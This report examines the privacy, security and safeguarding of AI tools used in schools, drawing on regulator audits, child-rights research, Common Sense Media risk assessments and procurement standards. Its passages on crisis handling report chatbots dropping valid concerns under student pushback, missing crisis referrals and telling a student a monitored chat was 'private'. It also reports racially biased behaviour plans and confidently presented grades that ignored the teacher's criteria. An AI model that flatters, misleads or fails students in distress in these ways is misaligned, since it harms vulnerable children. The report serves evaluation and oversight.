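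These findings have limits. A vendor that can't produce a record of a security test may still have carried one out. The EDDS Institute also writes of "several" or "multiple" cases without giving counts, so a fault might affect three platforms or seven. Even an exact count would be weak evidence about the wider market. If five of ten randomly chosen platforms had a fault, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all platforms with that fault would run from 19% to 81%.

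The institute did not name the vendors, citing legal and market sensitivity, so a school can't tell whether it uses one of the ten. The institute also recommends independent audits, which it conducts itself. Its full report was still forthcoming when it wrote to the Committee, and until others can read the evidence, they have to take its findings on trust.

The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, found similar problems in a larger set of audits, which covered 28 vendors during 2024 and 2025 (*Edtech examined*, 2026). Most vendors considered themselves "processors", companies that handle data only on a school's instructions. According to Turner, in *ICO Finds Widespread Failings in How Edtech Firms Handle Children's Data*, almost 70% of the 28 were "controllers" for some of the data, because they decided how to use it. Some used it to develop products or to train and test AI features.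 Around 70% couldn't show that schools or students had authorised these extra uses.

Almost 90% of the vendors, or about 25 of the 28, had incomplete records of what they did with students' data. About 70% either didn't clearly specify how long they kept it or couldn't justify the period. Schools Week reports that 70% failed to document data breaches or followed the wrong process for handling them. A vendor without proper records of its breaches can't reliably tell a school how many it has had.

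The vendors accepted 98% of the ICO's 596 recommendations. The British Educational Suppliers Association, which represents them, replied that the ICO had found substantial good practice and that the sector was willing to be open and improve. The ICO identified 118 examples of good practice and had received no evidence of actual harm to children. However, the audits were voluntary, and companies that expected to do badly had a reason not to take part. The ICO also excluded generative AI assistants and device-monitoring software, so its results provide almost no evidence of how a tutor like Tess's replies to students.

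The ICO didn't name the vendors either. Jen Persson, who runs the campaign group Defend Digital Me, objected that schools would be "none the wiser" about which products had broken the law. According to *The ICO's EdTech audit*, a commentary by the law firm Freeths, each company received its own confidential report. A school can partly get round the lack of names by asking its vendors whether they were among the 28 and, if so, whether it may read their reports.

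### Privacy promises

In *A child rights audit of GenAI in EdTech*, Atabey, Sylwander and Livingstone (2025) examined five tools that children in the UK use for learning: Character.AI, Grammarly, MagicSchool AI, Microsoft Copilot and Mind's Eye, an art tool for people with disabilities. They read each company's policies and marketing, tried the products and, where they could, ran Ghostery, a browser tool that lists the trackers on a web page. They did this between December 2024 and February 2025, and again in August 2025.

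MagicSchool advertised itself as "Independently evaluated as the safest and most privacy-focused AI platform". When the researchers opened a student account for a 12-year-old, they found advertising and analytics cookies switched on by default, which contradicted the company's privacy policy. The consent screen nudged the child towards accepting them all. Trackers from Amazon, Google Ads and Intercom, a customer-messaging company, were running while the student did an assignment set by a teacher.

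The headline of LSE's accompanying press release, *Classroom AI apps expose children to porn site trackers* (2025), is based on weaker evidence. The researchers linked the student's account to advertisers from erotic websites by following Intercom's connections in Ghostery. They acknowledge that such tools give only a limited view of what companies do with data. There is strong evidence that advertising trackers ran in a 12-year-old's account, but it is much less clear what, if anything, the erotic sites' advertisers learned about the child.

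Grammarly also used advertising trackers, despite promising not to for paid and education accounts. Copilot, which Microsoft officially offered only to adults at the time, activated advertising trackers when a child used it. LSE states that none of the five tools complied with UK data protection rules. This is the researchers' own legal assessment, and no regulator had ruled on the five tools together. The 5Rights Foundation, which campaigns for children's rights online, funded the study.

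In October 2025, Austria's data protection authority ruled on a related Microsoft product, Microsoft 365 Education, after the privacy group noyb filed a complaint on behalf of a student. Microsoft had treated the school as responsible for answering the student's request to see their data. The authority found that Microsoft had failed to give the student full access and had used tracking cookies unlawfully. Microsoft said the product met data protection standards and schools could keep using it. The dispute resembles the ICO's main finding because in both cases a company described itself as working for the school while using some of the data for its own purposes.

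Security promises are harder for outsiders to check, and a failure may come to light only after a break-in. In December 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission announced a case against Illuminate Education, which had promised to protect the student records its software holds for American schools. According to the Commission, a hacker used the login of an employee who had left more than three years earlier to reach the data of about 10 million students. The Commission alleged that the company had stored some of this data unencrypted and took nearly two years to tell some districts about the breach. A proposed settlement required Illuminate to set up a proper security programme and delete data it didn't need.

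None of Illuminate's failures involved AI, but an AI tutor depends on the same basic protections.

In February 2025, MagicSchool's chatbot also told a student that their conversation was "private", although the company's policies gave schools access to it. A student who thinks the conversation is private may confide more.

### What the tools told students in crisis

Atabey and colleagues also posed as a UK student with suicidal thoughts. In February and July 2025, MagicSchool's student support chatbot gave only American emergency contacts until the student corrected it, and then it offered British numbers. It did not alert teachers, who had to look through summaries of the conversations to find out that a student was in danger.

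The researchers don't report how many conversations they held, so readers can't calculate a failure rate. But giving a crisis helpline for the wrong country is a basic fault, and the researchers found it in both rounds, which suggests it didn't happen by chance. The company may not have known about the fault in July, because the report came out later that summer.

The children's media charity Common Sense Media has tested more products than anyone else in this field. Its testers write prompts that imitate what young people ask, in both single messages and longer conversations (*How we conduct AI risk assessments*). In January 2026 it rated the school version of Google's Gemini chatbot high risk. Its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) found that Gemini could recognise some clear signs of crisis in short chats but might miss them in longer ones. The chatbot also dropped well-founded concerns when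 the student disagreed, and sometimes followed a warning with advice that undermined it.

The assessment gives examples of these failures but no rates. Its findings about the controls are firmer because they concern whether a setting exists. Schools could decide which students had access to Gemini, but they couldn't switch off conversations about mental health and had little ability to receive alerts about worrying content. If Tess had confided in Gemini, the school could have found her message in its archive afterwards, but probably nobody would have known to look.

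Schools have even less control over the AI answers in Google Search. Common Sense Media (2026) reported in July that the answers repeatedly missed signs of children in crisis, and that schools and parents couldn't turn them off. A school that has blocked every chatbot may therefore still have one in the search engine on its laptops.

The most informative test so far is of a consumer product, ChatGPT for Teens. OpenAI launched it on 18 August 2026, promising stronger built-in protections for users aged 13 to 17. Common Sense Media had tested ChatGPT's handling of teenagers in July and early August, and after the launch it ran the same prompts again on the same kinds of accounts. The two rounds used more than 4,000 prompts in total. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) rated the product "unacceptable risk", the organisation's worst rating.

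| What OpenAI offered | What the testers found |
|---|---|
| Limits on sexual content | ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role-play |
| Alerts to parents in limited high-risk situations | No alerts from more than a dozen new accounts that discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating |
| Extra care with sensitive topics | After the launch, ChatGPT missed more than one in four of the referrals to crisis support that it should have made |
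| Less friend-like behaviour | ChatGPT still talked like a friend when teenagers treated it like a person |
| Automatic detection of users under 18 | Accounts registered to adults never switched to the teen version, even when the user claimed to be 13 |

None of the 13 new accounts produced an alert, so even with this small sample, the true chance of an alert from such an account is probably below about one in five. Accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations did produce alerts, so the software seems to respond to a pattern over time. That may be deliberate, since requiring a pattern would reduce false alarms, and OpenAI had promised alerts only in "limited" situations. But such a system will miss a student like Tess, who mentions her fear once, in the middle of a worksheet.

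OpenAI disputed the findings and said the tests did not reflect how its safeguards work, according to Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026). New test accounts could look different from a real teenager's account with months of history. This makes the objection somewhat reasonable for the alerts, but much less so for the missed referrals, because a student may need help in their first conversation.

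Another weakness of the comparison is that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model at around the same time, so the teen settings may not have caused every difference between the two rounds. This hardly matters to a family, because their child uses the model and the settings together.

Common Sense Media has interests that could bias its tests in either direction. *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) calls it an advocacy group, and the group urged OpenAI to stop marketing the product. Its testing institute also takes money from industry, including the makers of some of the technologies it evaluates, though it says it keeps full editorial control. These interests don't make the results wrong, but someone without either of them should repeat the tests.

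Other tests had similar results. Saha and colleagues cite research on companion chatbots, which people use for friendship and emotional support. The chatbots responded inappropriately in nearly 80% of simulated teenage crises and referred the teenager to suitable help in only 10%. Herlin's *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety* presents KORA, a benchmark covering 25 categories of risk to children. On average, the models failed in nearly half of the scenarios, and results differed clearly between the nine companies that made the models.

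KORA tests language models, not the products that vendors build on them. A model's score is a reason to ask what safeguards the vendor has added, but only a test of the finished tutor can show whether those safeguards work.

### Learning modes and teachers' assistants

Some safeguards are meant to protect students' learning. Gemini's Guided Learning mode asks questions to help students work through a problem, and ChatGPT's Study mode gives hints and step-by-step guidance. Common Sense Media found that students could leave Guided Learning whenever they liked, and that Gemini would write whole essays for them even with the mode on. ChatGPT for Teens added an option to show the answer, and students could easily get out of the study hours their parents had set.

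Students who want to learn may still benefit from these modes, but a teacher who sets homework in Guided Learning can't assume the class stayed in it. Google also lets teachers write their own instructions for Gemini and share the customised version with students, but students can ignore it and open the ordinary chatbot.

Tests of AI assistants for teachers found racial bias that teachers could hardly have noticed. In August 2025, Common Sense Media (2025) assessed four assistants, from Google, Khan Academy, Curipod and MagicSchool, and found moderate risks when schools introduced them without proper training and oversight. The testers asked for plans to help struggling students and varied the students' names. The assistants recommended more punitive measures for students whose names people tend to associate with Black Americans, and more supportive ones for students they seemed to treat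 as white, according to Chalkbeat's *AI teacher tools display racial bias when generating student behavior plans* (2025).

A teacher who asks for a plan for one student sees one plan, which may look sensible. The bias appears only when someone compares many plans for students who differ only in name. The usual promise that a teacher reviews everything therefore doesn't protect against this bias, however careful the teacher is. A vendor or district could run the comparison in an afternoon.

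Robbie Torney, who directs AI programmes at Common Sense Media, said vendors should consider removing the behaviour-plan feature until they could improve it. Common Sense Media's *AI Teacher Assistants* advises against using AI assistants for behaviour plans, progress reports or the formal plans that set out a disabled student's support. These documents draw on many sources over a long period, but the assistant has only what the teacher types in. The assessment found that the assistants could save teachers time on routine work, such as producing several versions of an assignment.

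The school version of Gemini had a similar problem with high-stakes documents. It would draft a notice moving a student to a different school placement, or an order to stay away from someone, without having the facts or the legal requirements. The drafts included no warning to the teacher that information was missing. It also gave grades that didn't match the teacher's marking criteria, and presented them in a confident tone.

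### Safeguards that worked

The same assessment rated Gemini high risk overall but its data protections favorably. Google didn't use students' conversations to train its models or target advertising, and it kept the transcripts. The chatbot consistently told students that it was a computer, refused romantic and sexual role-play, and ended conversations it classified as unsafe. Common Sense Media noted that ending them helps limit the decline in safety over long conversations.

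Tech & Learning's *Navigate AI with New Risk Assessments from Common Sense Media* reports that Common Sense Media rated Khanmigo, the nonprofit Khan Academy's tutor, as low-risk. A chatbot designed for schools can therefore do much better in these assessments than a general one, although the two ratings may come from different rounds of testing. Several vendors that the ICO audited switched off non-essential data use by default, and one developed its product with invented student records instead of real ones.

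The safeguards that held up tended to follow a clear rule, such as refusing sexual role-play, keeping a transcript or leaving a cookie off. Those that failed usually needed judgement about a particular child, such as whether a tired joke at 11 pm was serious. The pattern is only approximate, since MagicSchool left advertising cookies on even though turning them off requires no judgement.

A vendor can truthfully list working safeguards and still have an AI tutor that gives a student bad answers. A school that wants to know how well the tutor answers has to test that separately.

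### Los Angeles's "Ed" chatbot

In March 2024, the Los Angeles school district launched a chatbot called Ed, which it presented as a personal assistant for students and their families. A start-up called AllHere built it under a contract worth up to $6 million. Three months after the launch, AllHere furloughed most of its staff because it was short of money, and the district switched the chatbot off.

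The district had assured families that its chatbot, Ed, would protect students' information. A former AllHere engineer said that Ed put personal details into prompts that didn't need them, and that this broke the district's own data rules. The district's inspector general opened an investigation into the claims. The Federation of American Scientists treats the case as a warning about introducing AI in schools without enough testing, human oversight or accountability.

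AllHere went into bankruptcy. In November 2024, federal prosecutors in New York charged its founder with fraud and identity theft, alleging that investors had been misled by the founder about the company's revenue and customers. The charges don't concern students' data, and a charge is not a finding of guilt. But they suggest that calling some of the start-up's listed customers would have been a simple, useful check before the district signed.

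Users couldn't have checked the whistleblower's claims by testing Ed's replies. A parent who tried Ed in April 2024 might have got helpful, polite answers and had no way of knowing what the software was sending to other companies. Someone would have had to inspect the data leaving the system, with the vendor's cooperation or access guaranteed by the contract.

### Five ways a safeguard can fail

These failures differ in who can detect them and who can put them right.

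| Gap | Example | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| The control doesn't exist | Schools could not switch off Gemini's conversations about mental health | Ask the vendor to demonstrate the setting |
| The control exists but is off | MagicSchool let advertising cookies run in a 12-year-old's account unless someone refused them | Open a new student account and change nothing |
| The control is on but unreliable | ChatGPT missed more than one in four crisis referrals | Send many test messages, including some late in long conversations |
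| The control worked until an update | Some of ChatGPT's protections got worse after the teen version launched | Repeat the same test after every update |
| Outsiders can't test the control | Districts could not see how Illuminate stored passwords and records | Have an auditor inspect the system from the inside |

A control that is switched off is usually the easiest to fix if the school has access to the setting, because an administrator can change it in a few minutes. If students can switch a control off themselves, as with Guided Learning, the school needs the vendor to add a lock. ChatGPT's teen protections have a related weakness, since they may never start for a student who registered as an adult.

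Vendors are responsible for building missing controls. Until they do, each school has to decide whether to use the tool without them. A school with a counsellor on duty all day might accept a chatbot that sends no alerts for use during lessons, but it would have a harder time justifying the same chatbot in the evening, when no counsellor is on duty.

Faults are easiest to miss in controls that work some of the time, because these often pass a quick demonstration. A chatbot that misses one crisis referral in four will pass a single test 75% of the time and three in a row 42% of the time. Using 50 test messages makes the difference obvious, because that chatbot will miss 12 or 13 on average, while one that misses one in 20 will miss two or three. The messages should vary in wording and length, since Gemini did worse in long conversations than in short ones.

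Test results can go out of date as soon as the product changes. Anyone who tested ChatGPT in early August 2026 tested a version that teenagers began to lose access to two weeks later. A school therefore needs notice of each change, including a new model, to know when to repeat the test. Keeping the original messages and replies makes repeating the test much quicker and lets the tester show the vendor exactly what got worse.

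Outsiders can't test some controls. Atabey and colleagues couldn't examine Mind's Eye with Ghostery because the tool runs only as an app, and they found no privacy policy for it on the company's website. They also couldn't establish how Copilot works in practice inside Microsoft 365 Education. Without this information, an outsider can't tell a good safeguard from a missing one. The EDDS Institute and the ICO could examine more because vendors gave them access.

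Schools can run most of the other tests themselves with a dummy student account. They should warn the safeguarding lead first, because the tests might trigger dozens of alerts about the fictitious student.

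## What do certificates, contracts and purchasing checks establish?

Schools buying an AI tool rely mostly on certificates, seals and contract terms, which cover some risks well and others hardly at all.

### What the common assurances cover

| Assurance | What it examines | Who examines it | Who pays | What stays untested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type II report | Whether the vendor's security controls worked over a period, usually 3 to 12 months | An accounting firm | The vendor | The tool's replies, marks and alerts |
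| ISO 27001 certificate | Whether the vendor has a working system for managing security risks | A certification body | The vendor | The same |
| ISO 42001 certificate | Whether the vendor has a working system for managing AI risks | A certification body | The vendor | Whether the replies are good enough for a student |
| Privacy seal | Privacy policies and data practices, sometimes the product itself | The organisation that awards the seal | Usually the vendor | Replies, marks and most of the security |
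| Pledge | Nothing in advance | Nobody, unless a regulator investigates later | Nobody | Everything |
| Declaration against England's product safety standards | Whatever the vendor chooses to check | The vendor | The vendor | Anything the school doesn't test |
| Safer Technologies 4 Schools (Australia and New Zealand) | The vendor's answers and evidence on security, privacy and online safety | Assessors working for the education authorities | Mainly the school systems | How the tool teaches and answers individual students |

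SOC 2 is the American accounting profession's framework for reporting on how a company protects its customers' data. The vendor describes its system and lists its own controls, such as closing the account of an employee who leaves. Accountants then take a sample, perhaps 25 recent departures, and check when each account was closed. A district should ask for the whole report, because it lists the controls that failed and the products and suppliers the accountants left out. A maths platform's report may well leave out the company whose model generates the replies.

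An ISO 27001 certificate lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year in between. The vendor decides which parts of its business the certificate covers, so its AI tutor may not be included.

A security certificate is good evidence that a stranger is less likely to read Tess's message, but no evidence that the tutor will answer it well, because neither kind of audit involves typing a message into the tutor. Suppose the tutor had answered Tess by telling her to get back to her fractions. The auditors might still confirm that the platform encrypted her message, backed it up and restricted who could read it, and the vendor would pass. SOC 2 has an optional category on whether a system processes data accurately, but the accountants judge this against the vendor's own objectives.

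ISO 42001, published in 2023, is the most relevant standard. It requires a company to assess how its AI could affect people, assign responsibility for the risks and monitor the results. An auditor could therefore ask whether the vendor had considered frightened students and how it had tested its tool for such cases. But the standard sets no minimum level of performance. A vendor could record that its filter misses one disclosure in four, decide to accept that risk, and still get the certificate.

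Privacy seals vary more in how much checking they involve. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission approves some programmes that review their members' compliance with COPPA at least once a year. For other seals, the reviewer does little more than read the privacy policy. A pledge is weaker still, although regulators can treat a broken public promise as deception. Illuminate Education had signed the Student Privacy Pledge, and the pledge's organisers removed the company only after it had a data breach.

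A vendor's declaration that its product meets England's standards doesn't prove that it does, but it can be useful if it is specific enough to test. For example, a school can test the claim that "the safeguarding lead receives an alert within two minutes", but not a general statement such as "we comply with the standards".

Australia's ST4S scheme saves schools a lot of duplicated work because a vendor answers one long questionnaire and supplies evidence, and schools across the country can use the result. The assessors work for the buyers, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest in the other schemes. But the assessment relies mainly on documents, so it is a much better guide to where an AI tutor stores students' messages than to how it replies to them.

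### What the AFT standard requires

A contract can cover behaviour that certificates don't. In September 2026, the National Academy for AI Instruction and Microsoft signed a standard with ten principles. Logging and retention terms are only a small part of it, and several of the other principles are weaker than they first appear.

The standard forbids AI from making decisions for teachers and students "without allowing for meaningful human review or prior approval". Microsoft must therefore make a review possible, but nobody has to carry one out, and the standard doesn't define "meaningful". Microsoft's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools*, a fact sheet with the same title as the agreement, does tell schools that high-risk decisions "require human review".

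The standard also lists five prohibited uses, with "no exceptions":

- automated grading without human review;
- automated disciplinary decisions or recommendations based on an analysis of behaviour;
- automated placement decisions, such as ability groups or special education referrals;
- emotional or psychological assessment of students or educators;
- surveillance to predict their behaviour.

The academy promises only to instruct educators not to use AI in the listed ways. Microsoft doesn't have to block these uses in its products, and the standard explicitly places no obligations on districts. A teacher could let an AI tool grade thirty essays without reading any of them, and no one would be in breach. The fourth item on the list is also hard to apply, because a filter that looks for distress in students' messages arguably makes an emotional assessment, and the standard permits such filters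 elsewhere.

The terms on agentic features, which let AI act for a user by sending messages or submitting work, do bind the company. It must let schools disable these features for students. Features that would act for a student outside the company's own systems must be off until an authorised administrator turns them on. Safety features can stay on if they take no outside action without human review or controls the school has approved. The tutor could therefore alert a counsellor about Tess automatically, but it couldn't call the police by itself unless the school had approved that.

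Microsoft also must not give schools features designed to simulate friendship or foster emotional dependency. It must "evaluate risk mitigations" for self-harm, abuse and violence, including its crisis protocols. The standard doesn't specify how many disclosures a product may miss or who should receive an alert.

Its security terms are much more precise. Every year, companies must hire outside specialists to try to break into their systems (penetration tests), and they must fix the most serious findings within 30 days. They must also revoke a departing employee's access within 24 hours. That rule would have closed the old login the hacker used at Illuminate.

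The standard requires SOC 2 Type II, ISO 27001, ISO 27701 (a privacy standard) and ISO 42001 or an equivalent, but a company can sign while still working towards them. Microsoft aims to have ISO 42001 for its educational products by 31 December 2027. Its SOC 2 entry lists a renewal in September 2025 and a "bridge letter" through August 2026. For the months it covers, a bridge letter normally provides only the company's own assurance that its controls haven't changed since the last audit.

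The most independent check in the standard is a study of how well AI products in schools work for different groups of students. Microsoft has to fund it within 12 months, but the academy or a university chooses the researchers, and Microsoft can't edit, delay or suppress their findings. Such a study could be valuable, because testers have already found racial bias in AI behaviour plans that no single teacher could have noticed. However, the clause doesn't authorise using students' data beyond approved studies and aggregate findings, so the researchers may have to rely heavily on public or invented data and could miss problems that appear only in real classrooms.

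### Where the protections stop

If Microsoft breaks the standard, the academy has to allow a "reasonable" time for repairs, with no fixed limit. It can't expel the company just because the repairs are unfinished, as long as Microsoft is working on them diligently. If the breach remains unresolved, the academy can end Microsoft's participation and announce this publicly. In urgent cases, it can go to court straight away.

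Districts have remedies only after they add the protections to their own contracts. They can then seek damages, and can end a contract if Microsoft fails to correct a serious breach. How much they could recover depends on the rest of the contract, and software contracts often cap damages. Families aren't parties to any of these agreements, so they probably can't enforce them. Even a district that has adopted all the protections can't enforce Microsoft's duty to fund the equity study, because Microsoft owes that duty only to the academy.

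The standard covers generative AI products "primarily designed and marketed" for education. It excludes general-purpose software for writing, communication and search, even when a school pays for it. An AI assistant inside a word processor is therefore probably excluded, though a student may use it for homework more often than they use any AI tutor.

The agreement also lasts only two years unless both sides renew it, and Microsoft can leave earlier with 60 days' written notice. By the target date for ISO 42001, about two thirds of the first term will have passed. Some duties outlast the agreement, including the permanent ban on selling students' data or training AI models on it. Expulsion from the standard doesn't cancel terms already in a district's contract. A district should make sure that those terms also stay in force after a voluntary withdrawal.

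Microsoft has offered the protections to every American district since 1 November, and districts can add them without renegotiating. According to Keierleber's *Microsoft Pledges to Bake Safety Into Its AI for Schools*, about two dozen districts had expressed interest a month later, though not necessarily signed. The country has roughly 13,000 districts.

The terms Anthropic adopted on 10 November may reach schools faster. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Teachers unions, Anthropic sign binding AI safety and privacy pact for schools* (2026), which is based on a union press release, reports that they apply automatically to Anthropic's existing district agreements for Claude for Teachers, including those with districts that would never have requested them. The AFT (2026) puts the number of schools in the thousands. But Anthropic's *Claude for Teachers* page describes a product for educators only, in line with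 the company's minimum age of 18. The agreement therefore covers a tool for teachers, and it probably wouldn't bind another company that built a student tutor on Anthropic's model.

### What supporters and critics say

In an AFT press release, Randi Weingarten, the union's president, called the Microsoft deal "iron-clad" and said it had "real teeth". According to the release, students "can never be tracked", but the standard allows behavioural tracking if the school approves in writing. A better argument for the standard is that, in the absence of federal rules, it gives districts that adopt it rights they can enforce in court.

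Kelly Clancy, a New York parent who campaigned for a pause on classroom AI, told Keierleber that the standard was "a giant nothingburger" because it failed to address AI's effects on students' well-being and learning. That is too dismissive of the privacy terms and the ban on companion features. But Clancy is right about learning, since the standard doesn't require evidence that a product helps students learn.

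Others doubt the privacy protections too. The standard lets Microsoft improve its products using "telemetry", technical data with identifying details removed. *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI* (Sparks, 2026) cites research in which AI models re-identified people by combining scattered facts, though none of it used students' data. Sparks also reports that the academy began as a five-year, $23 million partnership between the AFT and Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The academy would therefore have to discipline companies that helped to set it up. That is a reason for a district to be ready to enforce the terms itself, though it doesn't make them any weaker.

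The National Education Policy Center, a research centre in Colorado, published a commentary mocking the union for working with Anthropic while the company encouraged teachers to upload student rosters, diagnostic data and attendance. Amelia Vance, a student privacy lawyer, told Keierleber that the Microsoft standard is far from the first industry-led effort.

Michael Mulgrew, who leads the AFT's New York City affiliate and helped announce the deal on the standard, also supports the city's one-year ban on student-facing AI tools. He wants trained teachers to examine the products before the city considers lifting the ban.

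### Two proposals for checks before purchase

The AFT standard mostly governs what happens after a school has chosen a product. The Federation of American Scientists wants states to make districts do more beforehand. For high-risk tools, a district would complete a checklist on error rates, bias, data, human oversight and appeals. The checklist would include who tested the product and whether they had a financial interest in its sale, and any claim that the product was "tested for bias" would need to come with the method and the numbers. The district would then publish an impact assessment with a two- to three-page summary for parents.

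Approval would end after three years unless the district could show that the tool was accurate, had educational benefits and produced no unexplained differences between groups of students. Each year, the district would report figures such as how often teachers overrode the AI's grades. For a few uses, including software that identifies objects as weapons, the memo recommends banning or strictly limiting the tools instead of requiring better documentation.

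The Parabola Center's *Student-First AI Policy*, a model policy for local districts, covers a wider range of products. It would require independent evidence of safety, privacy and effectiveness for any AI tool that a district considers for student use, whether or not the tool is high-risk. The centre wrote it with the campaign group Fairplay and the Critical Internet Studies Institute. Wintersmith and Rath (2026), in *New sample policy aims to shape rules for AI use in schools*, described it as new on 30 November.

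Under the first proposal, an AI maths tutor that only explains fractions might escape the full review, while one that suggests grades or monitors students' mental health probably would not. Vendors would therefore have a reason to understate what their products do. The Student-First policy avoids the classification problem, but small vendors may be unable to pay for independent studies, and many products could not enter schools until someone funded the studies.

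The Federation of American Scientists partly addresses cost by proposing a voluntary state list of approved products, with help for smaller vendors. The Student-First policy's starting point seems better for a student-facing tutor, because even a tutor with no role in grading may receive a message like Tess's. The policy doesn't demand the same evidence for a tool that checks the spelling in a teacher's newsletter, where it would be excessive.

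### Buying an AI tutor

Suppose a rural American district with 1,200 students and one technology coordinator is considering an AI maths tutor for grades 6 to 8. The licence costs $12,000 a year, and the vendor makes six claims.

| Claim | Evidence to demand | Test the district can run |
|---|---|---|
| "It detects distress and alerts staff" | Numbers of missed and false alerts, with the test messages, date and model version | Send scripted messages from a dummy student account, some of them in the evening |
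| "We are SOC 2 certified" | The full report, its dates, exceptions and list of excluded suppliers | Log in as a teacher and try to open another class's chats |
| "We never train AI on student data" | A contract term, a list of every company that receives data, and a signed annual statement | None; only an inspection from the inside could show this |
| "It raises maths scores" | An independent study with a comparison group, using the version on sale | A pilot, though probably too small to settle the question |
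| "Teachers stay in control" | A live demonstration of changing a mark and stopping the tutor | Plant wrong marks and count how many teachers correct |
| "You can leave at any time" | A sample export and the deletion schedule | Export the dummy student's records and open them without the vendor's software |

The study for the fourth claim should show whether a person approved the AI's messages. Eedi's good results, for example, came from supervised tutoring. The district's pilot would help teachers judge whether the tutor is usable. But with 100 students using it and 100 not, the pilot could reliably detect only gains of at least about 0.4 standard deviations, which is more than most school programmes achieve.

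For the distress test, a counsellor could write 40 worrying messages and 20 harmless ones, with about half of the worrying ones placed late in a long conversation. The district should set the pass mark before the test so that nobody is tempted to excuse a bad result. If it allows up to four misses in 40, a tutor that misses 5% of such messages has about a 95% chance of passing, and one that misses 25% has less than a 2% chance. A tutor that passes could still miss children in distress. The counsellor should read every missed message, because missing "he hits me" is more serious than missing a vague hint. The harmless messages give a rough estimate of how many false alarms staff would have to handle.

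The contract then has to keep the product close to the one the district tested.

**Updates.** The vendor should give notice, perhaps 30 days, before it changes the model, its instructions or the distress filter. The district should be able to repeat its test and, if the results get worse, suspend the tutor without paying. The AFT standard requires notice of material changes, but the 30-day period appears only in the academy's checklist, so a district should write it into its own contract. Under guidance in the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *Policy & Governance*, vendors should also tell districts when they add generative AI to an existing product. Districts should look especially closely at a change of model supplier. Under the AFT standard, a district can object to a new company that processes its data and, if the objection isn't resolved, end the subscription without penalty.

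The contract should name the fields the vendor will log, including staff decisions and their reasons, and state how long the vendor will keep the logs. The *2026 AI Guardrails Model Policy* (2026) from ExcelinEd, an American education policy group, proposes auditable records of student chats that school staff can read, and that parents can read on request. Parents' access would need an exception for messages about danger at home.

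The contract should give the district the right to appoint an auditor, or to use one that the state appoints. F3 Law's *Procurement Benchmarks for AI in K-12* (2024) includes an auditor selected by the district among the evidence to ask for. The AFT standard provides for certificates and test summaries but gives districts no general right to send in their own auditor. The contract should also allow tests with dummy accounts and let the district share the results with other schools, because confidentiality terms could otherwise prevent it from warning them about a fault.

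When a contract ends, the district should be able to export its records in a common format, at no charge, before the vendor deletes them. SREB, an education body for the southern states, warns that proprietary formats can lead to data loss and high costs when a school changes vendor. According to Anthropic's help page for Claude for Teachers, the company will return a departing district's data on request and delete its own copies within 30 days, except where the law requires it to keep them. Before the vendor deletes anything, a district should save any records it needs for open complaints. It could also begin with a one-term trial, as NEA's *Sample School Board Policy* suggests for tools without research behind them, provided the vendor agrees in advance on a way to end the trial.

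A small district may not get all of these terms. Even the largest districts can struggle, and Google has told districts that they would lose access to its search engine if they opted out of its AI features, Keierleber reports. If a vendor refuses most of the terms, that is still useful to know, especially if it won't allow the distress test.

### What a small district can afford

The scripted messages would take two people about a day, and checking the export and the teacher's login would take another hour or two. Several other checks are free. *The AI Toolkit for K-12 Education* recommends a vendor questionnaire from CoSN, an association of school technology leaders, and Common Sense Media's reviews of AI products. The Alaska Department of Education & Early Development offers a checklist for vetting AI vendors. The questionnaire and checklist help a coordinator ask the right questions, but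 the vendor supplies most of the answers, so the results are attestations.

Inspecting a product from the inside is too expensive for one small district. If an inspection cost $30,000, our district would spend two and a half times the product's annual licence fee on it. Fifty districts sharing the cost would pay $600 each. They would also have far more influence, because a vendor can more easily ignore one district with 1,200 students than a group with 60,000 in total.

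States could organise this. The Federation of American Scientists suggests partnerships with public universities, and ExcelinEd's *Preparing Our Schools* proposes independently reviewed, state-run "sandbox" pilots in which vendors would try out products under supervision. ST4S shows that many school systems can share one assessment of security and privacy. A similar scheme for AI tutors could keep a private bank of test messages, run them after every major update and publish how many the filters missed. The messages would have to stay secret and change regularly, or vendors could tune their filters to pass.

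Shared testing would leave districts with much less to do. Each district would still have to check its own settings and send a test alert one evening to see whether someone on its staff responds.

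## Should students' use of AI wait until its safety is verified?

Most districts have no access to shared testing of that kind, so they must decide whether students may use AI tools that have not been independently tested. People who want to wait argue that a vendor should first show its product is safe and useful, as a drug company must before it sells a medicine. People who want supervised use to continue argue that students also lose something by waiting, and that whoever takes a tool away should show it does more harm than good. There is so little good evidence either way that the side with the burden of proof will usually lose.

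### The case for a pause

In April 2026, the American children's advocacy group Fairplay published *Coalition of Organizations and Experts Calls for Pause on Generative AI*, a statement signed by more than 250 experts and organisations. It asks for a five-year pause on all student-facing generative AI from preschool to the end of high school. The signatories argue that chatbots do the thinking children need to practise, and that children can come to depend on them. They add that AI products have neither the licences nor the codes of ethics that teachers and therapists need to work with children.

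They also argue that chatbots produce so much unpredictable text that teachers can hardly catch the false information in it. The arithmetic for a class of thirty supports this. But their claim that students who study with a chatbot do worse on tests than students without one, even if its makers have set it not to give answers, is too strong. In Eedi's trial, students who chatted with a supervised model did better on the next unit's first question than those who got only written hints.

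Before AI products return, the signatories want proof that the products improve learning without doing students' thinking, that students won't use them to cheat, and that they offer "absolute safety". The signatories also want neutral third parties to audit existing products during the pause.

Parents' groups have mostly asked for shorter pauses. Class Size Matters' *Parents, teachers, students and advocates rally at City Hall for a moratorium* (2026) describes a New York petition, with nearly 2,000 signatures, for a two-year pause. Haimson's *Please enact a two-year moratorium on the use of generative AI* asks for the pause to include AI embedded in curricula and products that mine students' data. In Los Angeles, a leader of the parents' group Schools Beyond Screens told LAist that the district should start again by asking what benefit the tools bring. Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom*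 (2026) reports that candidates for Chicago's school board have been signing a pledge for a three-year moratorium.

### What New York and Los Angeles restricted

The two largest American school districts announced restrictions on the same day, 2 September 2026.

| | New York City | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|
| Students affected | Nearly 600,000, from the programme for two-year-olds to grade 8 | About 378,000, in all grades |
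| What the district stopped | Software with student-facing generative AI | Generative AI on district devices and accounts |
| Period | 2026–27 school year | 2026–27 school year |
| Exceptions | Assistive technology for disabled students and some tools for those learning English | None reported |
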